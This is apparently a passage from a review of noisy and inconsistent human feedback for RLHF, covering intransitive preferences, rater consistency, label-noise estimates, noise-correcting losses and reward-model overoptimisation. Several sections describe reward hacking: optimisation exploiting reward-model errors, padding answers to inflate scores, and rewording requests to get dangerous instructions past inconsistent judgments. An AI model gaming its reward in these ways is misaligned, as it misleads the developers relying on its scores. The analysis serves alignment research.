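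Regenwetter and colleagues treat all the variation in a person's choices as changes of preference and none of it as error. They defend the idea that people have a sensible ranking at any given moment, but give up the idea that the ranking stays the same. Preferences can also be unstable without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this pattern in people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using the same test.

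Birnbaum objects that the test can miss circular preferences because it uses only the overall share of choices for each pair. Suppose a person makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they prefer the reverse. Their preferences are circular in every round, but their choice shares are almost the same as the professor's, so they pass the test.

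The true-and-error model can distinguish them from the professor because it uses information about which answers occur together in the same round. Birnbaum shows this with invented data from 200 rounds that pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test. The model fits these data almost perfectly if the person has a circular preference in 66% of the rounds and a non-circular one in the rest, with error rates of about 20%, but it fits badly if circular preferences are ruled out. Tversky's surviving data don't show which answers came from the same round, so nobody can fit the model to them. Birnbaum nevertheless agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for circular preferences is weak.

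*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model of circular preferences and a model of changing but non-circular preferences predict exactly the same choice probabilities. The paper suggests using decision times or brain imaging to tell them apart.

Later experiments have not ended the dispute. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many people's majority choices form circles, as their model predicts. But this result uses Tversky's standard, which the professor would also fail. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies, including Regenwetter and colleagues', did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Changing preferences are probably the more common problem for preference learning.

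### How consistent are the people who rate AI?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), where 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When a PluriHarms rater scored two wordings of the same request, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

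In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges as inconsistent because the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer to the same prompt, and a rater can reasonably score two different answers differently.

They examined 44 of these cases more closely, in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Most of the other five cases looked like careless reading or confusion about the task.

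All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions rather than moral or political ones. This is only weak evidence against the worry that raters have no opinions on the questions that matter most, because just four of the 44 cases involved moral or political questions and the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

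Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, so keeping only these raters would raise the overall average by about half that. They report that in simulated votes with five raters per prompt, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

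It is unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The percentage could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the two counts combined, 28, out of about 150. Leaving out a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, but the paper does not compare its results with a random split.

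A bigger problem is that they measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, instead of repeating questions. They divided how much a person's scores varied within a theme by how much the scores varied in random groups of prompts, and interpreted a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Suppose one rater judges prompts by theme, giving a harm score of 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 30 to every prompt about money. Their ratio is 0. Another rater judges by what the prompt asks for, giving 90 to requests for dangerous instructions and 10 to requests for help, whatever the theme. Their scores vary as much within a theme as between themes, so their ratio is about 1, even if they would give the same scores every time. The first rater also marks requests for help with self-harm as very harmful, which could explain why raters with low ratios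 tend to be stricter, even if everyone's preferences are stable.

The result shows that the choice of raters can change which prompts count as harmful, and that the two halves differ in a consistent direction. It doesn't show that the less consistent half lacked preferences, or that leaving them out brings the verdicts closer to what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The data also differs from ordinary RLHF data, since the raters were all based in the United States and judged prompts instead of a model's answers.

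A developer could measure consistency more directly by repeating questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and letting raters say they are unsure. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 labelling job.

### Learning without a single reward function

Inconsistent preferences can still be predictable. No single reward function fits the professor's choices over a whole week, but a learner given the day can predict every choice from the distance to each place. Similarly, a model given a question's wording could learn that raters judge one wording more harshly than another.

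Even circular preferences can be learned. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. A reward function gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three percentages. A network that takes both answers as input and predicts which one raters will choose can learn them, because it doesn't have to score each answer separately.

A model that allows any pattern of preferences needs more data than a reward function. For 16 answers, it has 120 separate pairs to estimate, while a reward function has 15 differences. It also can't infer how A compares with C from how each compares with B, unless it has learned some other regularity that connects them.

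A system that has learned a circular preference still has to choose an answer, even though every answer loses to some other one 70% of the time. If it picks A, B or C at random with equal probability, its pick will be preferred half the time over any one of the three, counting a match between identical answers as half a win. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, guarantees that for any set of pairwise preferences, some random mixture wins at least half the time against every option, with ties counted the same way.

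Even if a model correctly predicts a rater's inconsistent judgments, someone still has to decide which of them a system should act on. The model could predict that the rater would give 100 to one version of the reactor request and 0 to the other. If a chatbot followed both predictions, anyone could get the dangerous instructions by rewording the request. Perhaps the chatbot should instead follow the judgment the rater would make after seeing both versions.

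Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models of noise could fit the inconsistencies, but argue that a careless answer, a constructed preference and a non-attitude call for different treatment. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, infers the true label behind their answers, and gives more weight to labels on which raters agree. It reports better results than widely used RLHF methods. The method makes sense for careless answers, but a non-attitude has no true label to infer.

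A wrong guess does little harm when people have no preference because they don't care. A rater with no view on greetings probably loses nothing whichever greeting the chatbot uses. A wrong guess matters more when people haven't formed a view but would care about the result. Their first answer may then influence what they come to want. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

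## How noisy is the feedback given to language models, and how much does it matter?

Nobody has a record of raters' true preferences, so researchers can't measure the flip rate of real feedback directly. They usually measure disagreement instead, either among raters or between raters and another judge, and many papers call this disagreement noise.

Disagreement between two judges is usually higher than the flip rate of either. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers judging answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The paper counts a judgment as noisy if it differs from a ground truth, such as an expert's judgment, but experts make mistakes too. If the crowdworker and the expert err independently and equally often, the formula for a rater who answers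 twice applies, and disagreement of 19% to 37% would mean a flip rate of about 11% to 25%.

The gap between the disagreement rate and the flip rate grows with more raters. The four raters in MultiPref disagreed on roughly 39% of pairs. Leaving ties aside, four raters with a flip rate of 12% would disagree that often even if they all had the same preferences. The true flip rate may be lower, since Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to other causes. However, errors that all the raters share don't show up as disagreement.

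### When people and models disagree

In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. Gao and colleagues list studies in which AI judges disagreed with 28% to 30% of these labels, and they count this as noise in the AI judgments. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found a similar amount of disagreement but took it as a sign that the human labels were unreliable. The disagreement rate alone fits both readings, because 28% could mean that only the AI makes mistakes, that only the people do, or that each is wrong about 17% of the time.

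Yeh and colleagues used a committee of eight reward models that had scored well on the RewardBench test. For each pair of answers in HH-RLHF, they counted how many of the models preferred the one the human rater had chosen.

| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
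| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee therefore disagreed with about 26% of the labels. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the rater chose an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Others are hard to call right or wrong. When a user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, the rater had to choose between an admission of not knowing and a question about whether the user had a breed in mind.

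To find out why the labels and the committee disagreed, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 40 pairs from each row of the table, with the option of calling both answers good or both bad. The more reward models agreed with the original label, the more often the three people did too, so the committee's votes carry information about which labels are wrong.

Only some of the disputed labels were mistakes. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the pairs where no reward model agreed with the original label, and most of the three people also rejected it, to clear mislabelling. In the rest, the question was a matter of taste, people applied different standards, or both answers were harmful or irrelevant. Clear mistakes of this kind therefore make up at most about 5% of the dataset, an estimate based on a few dozen pairs. The pairs with one to three votes would add some more. Where the three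 people couldn't agree, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases.

The harmlessness pairs look worse partly because raters had to choose between two bad answers. The reward models also could not reject both answers, so their votes against a label on such pairs don't show that it is wrong. The models may also share a bias, for instance towards length, in which case they would all score a longer answer higher even when a careful rater preferred the short one. Im and Li cite this work as evidence that HH-RLHF contains more than 25% noise, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a claim.

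### What an automatic detector flags

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look implausible given a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
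| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures can't be rates of random error. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, even a perfect judge would agree with only 52.2% of the labels, but Gao and colleagues list a reward model that agreed with about 74%. Similarly, random flips at 39% would limit agreement with HH-RLHF's labels to 61%, but AI judges have reached 70% to 72%.

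One possible reason for the high figures is the form of the labels. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 pairs in its training set, which suggests that the detector considered each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled, because the detector would assess it without the answer that beat it. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have scores for individual answers, so they don't have this problem. The gap between 4% and 39% may therefore be a poor measure of how careful the raters were.

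A low figure doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. If every rater overvalued length to the same degree, a classifier would learn the same bias and the detector would have nothing to flag. The detector would be more likely to flag the labels of a rater who didn't share the bias.

### Adding noise on purpose

Since real flip rates are uncertain, researchers often study the effects of noise by adding it to labels they treat as correct. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with small models. They trained a network with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the true reward. A model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, and the one in each pair that scored higher was labelled as better. The researchers reversed a chosen share of these labels, then trained the smaller model on the results with direct preference optimisation.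 They measured how often the trained model's output scored higher than the output of the same model before this training.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but less than half the time with 50% wrong, at which point the labels were random.

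The square rule explains why the damage accelerates, since it makes each noisy label worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one.

| Flip rate | Error-free labels worth about as much as 100,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 |
| 45% | 1,000 |

Raising the noise rate from 10% to 20% removes less than half of the remaining information, which a large dataset can make up for. An increase from 40% to 45% does more damage because it removes three-quarters of the little information left at 40%.

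Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise. In the first, every label was equally likely to flip. In the second, flips followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of them fell on close pairs. In the third, they added random amounts to the scores before comparing them. At the same overall rate, all three did about the same harm. This is surprising, since picking the worse of two nearly equal answers should do little harm. The reason may be that they measured results by win rate, which counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one.

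### More labels or clearer differences

Im and Li calculate how much noise training can withstand. In their model, the items to be judged form two clusters in the language model's internal representation, one for each correct answer. The clusters must be far enough apart, and γ measures how tightly packed each one is. With N labels, the trained model gets almost every new comparison right as long as the flip rate is below

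½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(ln N / N)

where C is a constant. The subtracted term shrinks as N grows, so with enough labels the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. But loosely packed clusters make the term larger. Reducing γ from 2 to 1/8 multiplies it by 8.5, and making up for that takes more than 70 times as many labels. As the flip rate nears one half, the error on new comparisons rises to 50% in almost a straight line.

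Im and Li tested this on statements that either express a certain trait or don't, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy withstood more noise for a trait whose two kinds of statement were far apart in the model's representation ("willingness to make acausal trades") than for one where they were closer together ("desire to remove safety precautions"). Robustness to noise was lowest in the smallest model, which separated the statements least, and highest in an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, which separated them most. They therefore suggest measuring the separation before training and, if it is small, using a method designed for noise.

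These statements have a definite right answer that is fairly easy to see. The differences between two long replies to the necklace question are probably harder for a model to separate cleanly, so training on such pairs would tolerate less noise for the same number of labels.

### Why training suffers when the preference is identifiable

If labels are flipped less than half the time, and equally often whichever answer is preferred, unlimited labels would reveal which answer most people prefer. Training can still go wrong because real datasets are limited and developers spread their labels over many kinds of question. If 100,000 labels with a 30% flip rate are as informative as 16,000 error-free ones, that may be plenty to learn that people dislike insults but far too few to learn what they want from legal advice.

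A large network can also memorise individual errors. Suppose a dataset has ten similar pairs and three of their labels are wrong. Ideally, the network would learn from these labels that the better answer wins about 70% of the time. With enough capacity, it can instead predict all ten labels exactly by finding a difference in wording that happens to set the three wrong ones apart. It will then apply this false rule to new answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute poor generalisation in reward models to both noisy labels and reliance on superficial cues such as length.

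Pan and colleagues argue that memorising errors is inevitable, because the expected training loss is a mixture:

(1 − e) × loss on the true label + e × loss on the wrong label

But if e is below one half and there is plenty of data, the best fit to this mixture still ranks the right answer first, though with less confidence. Memorisation becomes a problem when the network has too few similar examples for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

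An average flip rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose raters err on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of close ones, and each kind makes up half the data. The average is 25%, but by the square rule a label on an easy pair is worth 81 times as much as one on a close pair. A chatbot trained on this data would learn to avoid blunders long before it learned finer distinctions. Once it rarely blunders, most comparisons between its answers will be close.

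### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can change the training loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let L(label) be the ordinary loss if the recorded label is right, and L(reverse) the loss if the opposite is right. The loss that Chowdhury and colleagues use is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(reverse)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose A is truly better, and the label is correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e. When we average the corrected loss over both cases, the terms for B cancel and the terms for A add up to (1 − e)² − e², or 1 − 2e, times the ordinary loss for A. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss we would have had without errors.

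For example, suppose e is 0.3 and the model gives A an 80% chance of being better. The ordinary loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label, is 0.22 if the label favours A and 1.61 if it favours B. The corrected losses are −0.82 and 2.65. If A really is better, the label favours A 70% of the time, so the corrected losses average 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label. But they are much further apart than the ordinary losses, so removing the distortion also adds random variation from label to label during training.

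The correction matters most for strength of preference, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model underestimates when labels flip at random. If 95% of error-free labels would favour response A, a 30% flip rate shrinks the estimated reward difference from 2.9 to 0.75.

Overestimating the flip rate is dangerous. Suppose a developer assumes 30% when the real rate is 10%. If 60% of error-free labels would favour response A, 58% of the actual labels do, and the correction turns this into 70%. If 90% would favour A, 82% of the actual labels do, and the correction turns this into 130%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training pushes the rewards for the two responses apart without limit.

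### Letting the flip rate vary

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead give each comparison its own flip rate ε and use the loss

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label being the true preference. The expression in square brackets is the chance of seeing that label after possible flips, so the model learns to predict the noisy labels while keeping p as its estimate of the true preference.

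This loss and the fixed correction treat suspicious labels differently. Suppose the model gives a label only a 1% chance of being right. Ordinary training adjusts the model strongly towards the label, with a weight of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction at a flip rate of 30% raises the weight to 1.74, and other labels are meant to cancel the mistake. With ε at 0.3, Xu and colleagues' loss lowers it to 0.013, so the label has almost no effect. If ε is 0.5, the weight is zero, and above 0.5 the model learns from the opposite of the label. This protects a model that is already mostly right, but it could also stop correct labels from fixing something false that a model has learned.

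Xu and colleagues estimate the flip rate ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the scores that the model being trained gives them. They first fit the flip rates using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the rates and the language model. The method assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's real intentions and that flips come from outside influences, such as distraction. Researchers can't confirm these assumptions from the labels, because a weak preference and a stronger one with more flips can produce the same share of votes.

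The estimate also stays the same if the two answers swap places. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when answers are long, or when their lengths differ greatly, but not that raters tend to prefer the longer one. In the necklace example, it could not represent the error that makes most raters choose the wrong answer.

### Leaving labels out

Developers can also drop suspicious labels instead of correcting them. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only high-confidence comparisons helped for certain kinds of noise, but holding the model closer to its starting point did not.

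Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. It worked best when the share of labels left out was about equal to the share that were wrong, so the developer still needs some idea of the noise rate. It reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer with added noise. They acknowledge that it could fail if errors follow a consistent pattern that looks like a real preference. It could also remove minority views, since a label can differ from similar ones because the rater has unusual tastes.

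### Estimating the noise from a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds a small set of labels known to be correct, because error rates generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. It deals with ratings of single answers as good or bad instead of comparisons between answers. Each answer has two error rates: the chance μ that it is rated bad if it is good, and the chance ν that it is rated good if it is bad.

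A network first guesses both rates for every answer. The method uses them to convert each noisy rating r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

It then compares these estimates with the clean ratings of similar answers and adjusts the guessed rates until the two match as closely as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model with the corrected loss, extended to handle two error rates.

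The paper proves that the estimated rates converge to the true ones, but only under strong assumptions. The guessed rates must add up to less than 1, and every answer in the data must have both truly good and truly bad answers close to it. If every answer similar to a given one is bad, the data can't show how often raters would mistake a good one for a bad one.

Even that isn't enough by itself. If a share q of similar answers is truly good, the share rated good is

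ν + (1 − μ − ν)q

Clean ratings of similar answers reveal q, but this leaves one equation for two unknown rates. If q is one half and half the noisy ratings are good, both rates could be 0, 20% or 40%. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the matching works separately for truly good and truly bad answers, as if the noisy ratings were already sorted into those two groups.

A developer can measure the flip rate directly by having experts repeat comparisons that ordinary raters have already made. If the ordinary raters disagreed with the experts on 150 of 500 comparisons, and the experts were right, the estimated flip rate would be 30%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Estimating separate rates for different kinds of comparison would take more checks.

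CleanRM nevertheless did well in experiments that kept 5% of the training labels clean and added artificial errors to the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average rating every time.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
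| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Same flip rate for every answer | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from letting the error rates vary between answers. Language models trained with the reward models also benefited. One 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 0.67 without correction to 0.79 with CleanRM.

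### Artificial errors and human ones

To score these methods, researchers need labels they can treat as correct. Pan and colleagues therefore used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, in both papers. They did not test their methods on HH-RLHF or SHP, where correcting real errors might matter most.

The original labels may also contain errors that the raters shared, and these experiments treat those errors as correct. If the people who rated HelpSteer overvalued a confident tone, a method would score well by reproducing that bias. Gao and colleagues' scoring network has the same weakness, because it learned from human comparisons. If it scored long answers too highly, a language model could raise its win rate by padding its answers.

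Artificial errors may also be easier to correct than human ones. In the CleanRM experiments, the chance of an error depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on the clean labels, so another network given the same text had a good chance of learning the pattern. Human errors can depend on things that aren't in the text, such as how tired the rater was or whether they knew the subject. Gao and colleagues added only one kind of noise at a time and note that real data can mix several.

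Yeh and colleagues tested a remedy on real human labels. They cleaned HH-RLHF automatically, guided by the causes of unreliability they had found, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. GPT-4 rated its answers as better than or tied with those of a model trained on the original data 77% of the time. This suggests that errors in the original labels hurt training. But GPT-4's ratings may reflect preferences it shares with other AI models, and they don't show that the people who supplied the labels would prefer the new answers.

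A better test would be to have people judge the same pairs twice, once under ordinary conditions and once with time to check facts and reconsider. Developers could then train one reward model on the ordinary labels and another on corrected versions of those labels, and see which model better predicts the careful judgments.

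## How accurate must learned preferences be before a system optimises for them?

Training a language model against a reward model is a search for high-scoring answers. An answer may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search finds more answers of both kinds.

Suppose the true values of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero, so the reward model is right on average. But an answer that scores 4 probably owes its score to value and error equally, so we should expect it to be worth only 2. When both are normal with mean 0,

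expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, an answer scoring 4 would be worth only 0.4 on average.

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If value and error have equal spreads, the best of 10 answers scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3. The gap between score and value grows with n, but the value also grows, so errors of this kind make the search less useful than it appears from the scores but never harmful.

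### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3, is one example. The table compares it with normal errors of the same variance, using the same true values as before.

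| Score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 20 almost always comes from a huge error, so it gives almost no information about the answer's value. An answer scoring 4 is the better choice.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider scores whose errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails. They prove that as the score threshold for selecting answers rises, the selected answers end up no better on average than unselected ones. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

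RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't always stop a system from exploiting errors in the learned scores. Developers usually measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats. Suppose the starting model produces an answer overrated by a million points once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Raising that to once in 10,000 adds about 100 points to the average score but only 0.003 nats of drift, and the other 9,999 answers are no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding 100 points to the average would require at least 5,000 nats of drift.

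Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. On random text and chatbot text, the scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best text from this search in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was a poor way to exploit that model.

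Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. They concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. They also note that capping each answer's score would prevent the catastrophic case. Capping only the average score would not, because a few wildly overrated answers could raise the average to the cap with almost no drift.

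### Early measurements of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pursuing a learned reward so hard that the true reward levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

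The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the drift in nats, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. In the first formula the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice that, or at four times the drift. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

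Larger reward models and more labels improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same labels instead of one didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many labels improved it substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

The answer with the higher gold score always won, so the gold model's labels contained no noise, and the small models' errors must have come from their size and limited data. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true value always rises with the score. The errors therefore either had some other distribution or depended on the answers' value. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model might have learned to favour length. A search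 would then keep adding words after the useful content had run out, raising the score while making the answer worse.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A correction for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but didn't stop overoptimisation.

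### How far a given number of labels can go

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear formula for the effect of more labels. In September 2026, the three researchers behind the sign estimator proposed one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them suitable. A developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and can let the system drift by at most K nats. However the developer uses the labels, the average gain over the starting model satisfies

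gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms are separate limits, one from drift and the other from the labels. With K nats of drift, a system can't shift its choices far enough towards good answers to gain more than σ√(2K). The M labelled comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Every answer outside the comparisons looks average, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

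If p is 10% and the drift is unlimited, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.9. If the developer permits only 2 nats of drift, the limit is 2 standard deviations with either dataset.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of the limit by choosing the comparisons well. For M comparisons, their method picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once. With 100,000 comparisons, that is 447 answers, about 45 of which would suit a given prompt. If the labels are error-free, the system can pick the best of the 45, which is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

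Another theorem covers noisy labels, assuming that errors are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The upper limit is the same, and the achievable gain still grows as √min{K, ln M}, though its constant depends on the noise. The proof ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. In the example, each share is an average over 446 comparisons, so most of the random error cancels. As the number of answers grows, the expected gap between the chosen answer and the best one shrinks to zero.

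In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They tested each one on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. In a second version they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The table shows how much of the variation (R²) in peak gold score different formulas explained as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000.

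| Reward model | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, with or without noise. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. For the smallest model, the two fits were statistically indistinguishable, and ln M fitted the noisy results slightly better. For the larger models, √(ln M) fitted significantly better with error-free labels, but the 4-billion-parameter model had no noisy run. A good fit describes only the shape of the curve, so noise could still have lowered the gains.

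### What this says about noise

Overoptimisation occurred in 2022 experiments with error-free labels, so cleaning up noisy labels can't fully prevent it. Noise makes a reward model worse, as the experiments with deliberately reversed labels showed. But if the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of labels, the loss from noise may be modest in a large dataset. By the square rule, uniform flips at 33.6% would make 300,000 labels worth about 32,000 error-free ones, lowering the gain by only about 9%. For the same reason, collecting ten times as many labels would increase the gain only slightly.

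Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover errors that raters share, such as overvaluing length. The theorem assumes noise that never makes the worse answer more likely to win than the better one, and in the experiments the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. The proof assumes that the reward model gives each answer its expected true reward given all the labels. The answer a search picks then has, on average, a true reward equal to its score, so once the search has used all the information in the labels, searching further neither raises nor lowers true reward. Trained reward models don't meet this assumption. The experiments found the peak by scoring answers with the gold model at every n, which a developer working with human preferences cannot do. They also only selected among answers that an ordinary language model had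 already written, so they didn't test what a system might find if it were trained to increase the score.

### Must the reward model be right everywhere?

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, John Wentworth tells Eli Tyre that errors in a reward model are tolerable if they are small everywhere. He thinks Goodhart's law is about how a measure generalises.

If a reward model's scores are never off by more than c, the top-scoring answer is at most 2c worse than the best one, no matter how many answers are searched. A low average error does not guarantee this. For example, a reward model could score 999,999 answers in a million exactly right and overrate the last one by 20. Its average error would be 0.00002, but a search through all million would probably pick the overrated answer.

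Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise how many pages he read per day, and drifted towards lighter books. Light books aren't an exotic case, so he saw this as a failure of approximation. But page count was a very poor measure of the worth of light books, so it didn't meet Wentworth's condition either.

The condition is sufficient, but stricter than necessary. Wentworth accepts that errors can matter less for bad outcomes that also score badly, because a search for high scores wouldn't favour them. A system with limited drift also can't reach every answer. And in the theorem on light tails, errors can be arbitrarily large while true value keeps rising. One commenter on the dialogue raised this point, and another replied that it treats the score as true value plus a well-behaved error, whereas a reward model may match what people want only in familiar situations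 and be unrelated to it elsewhere.

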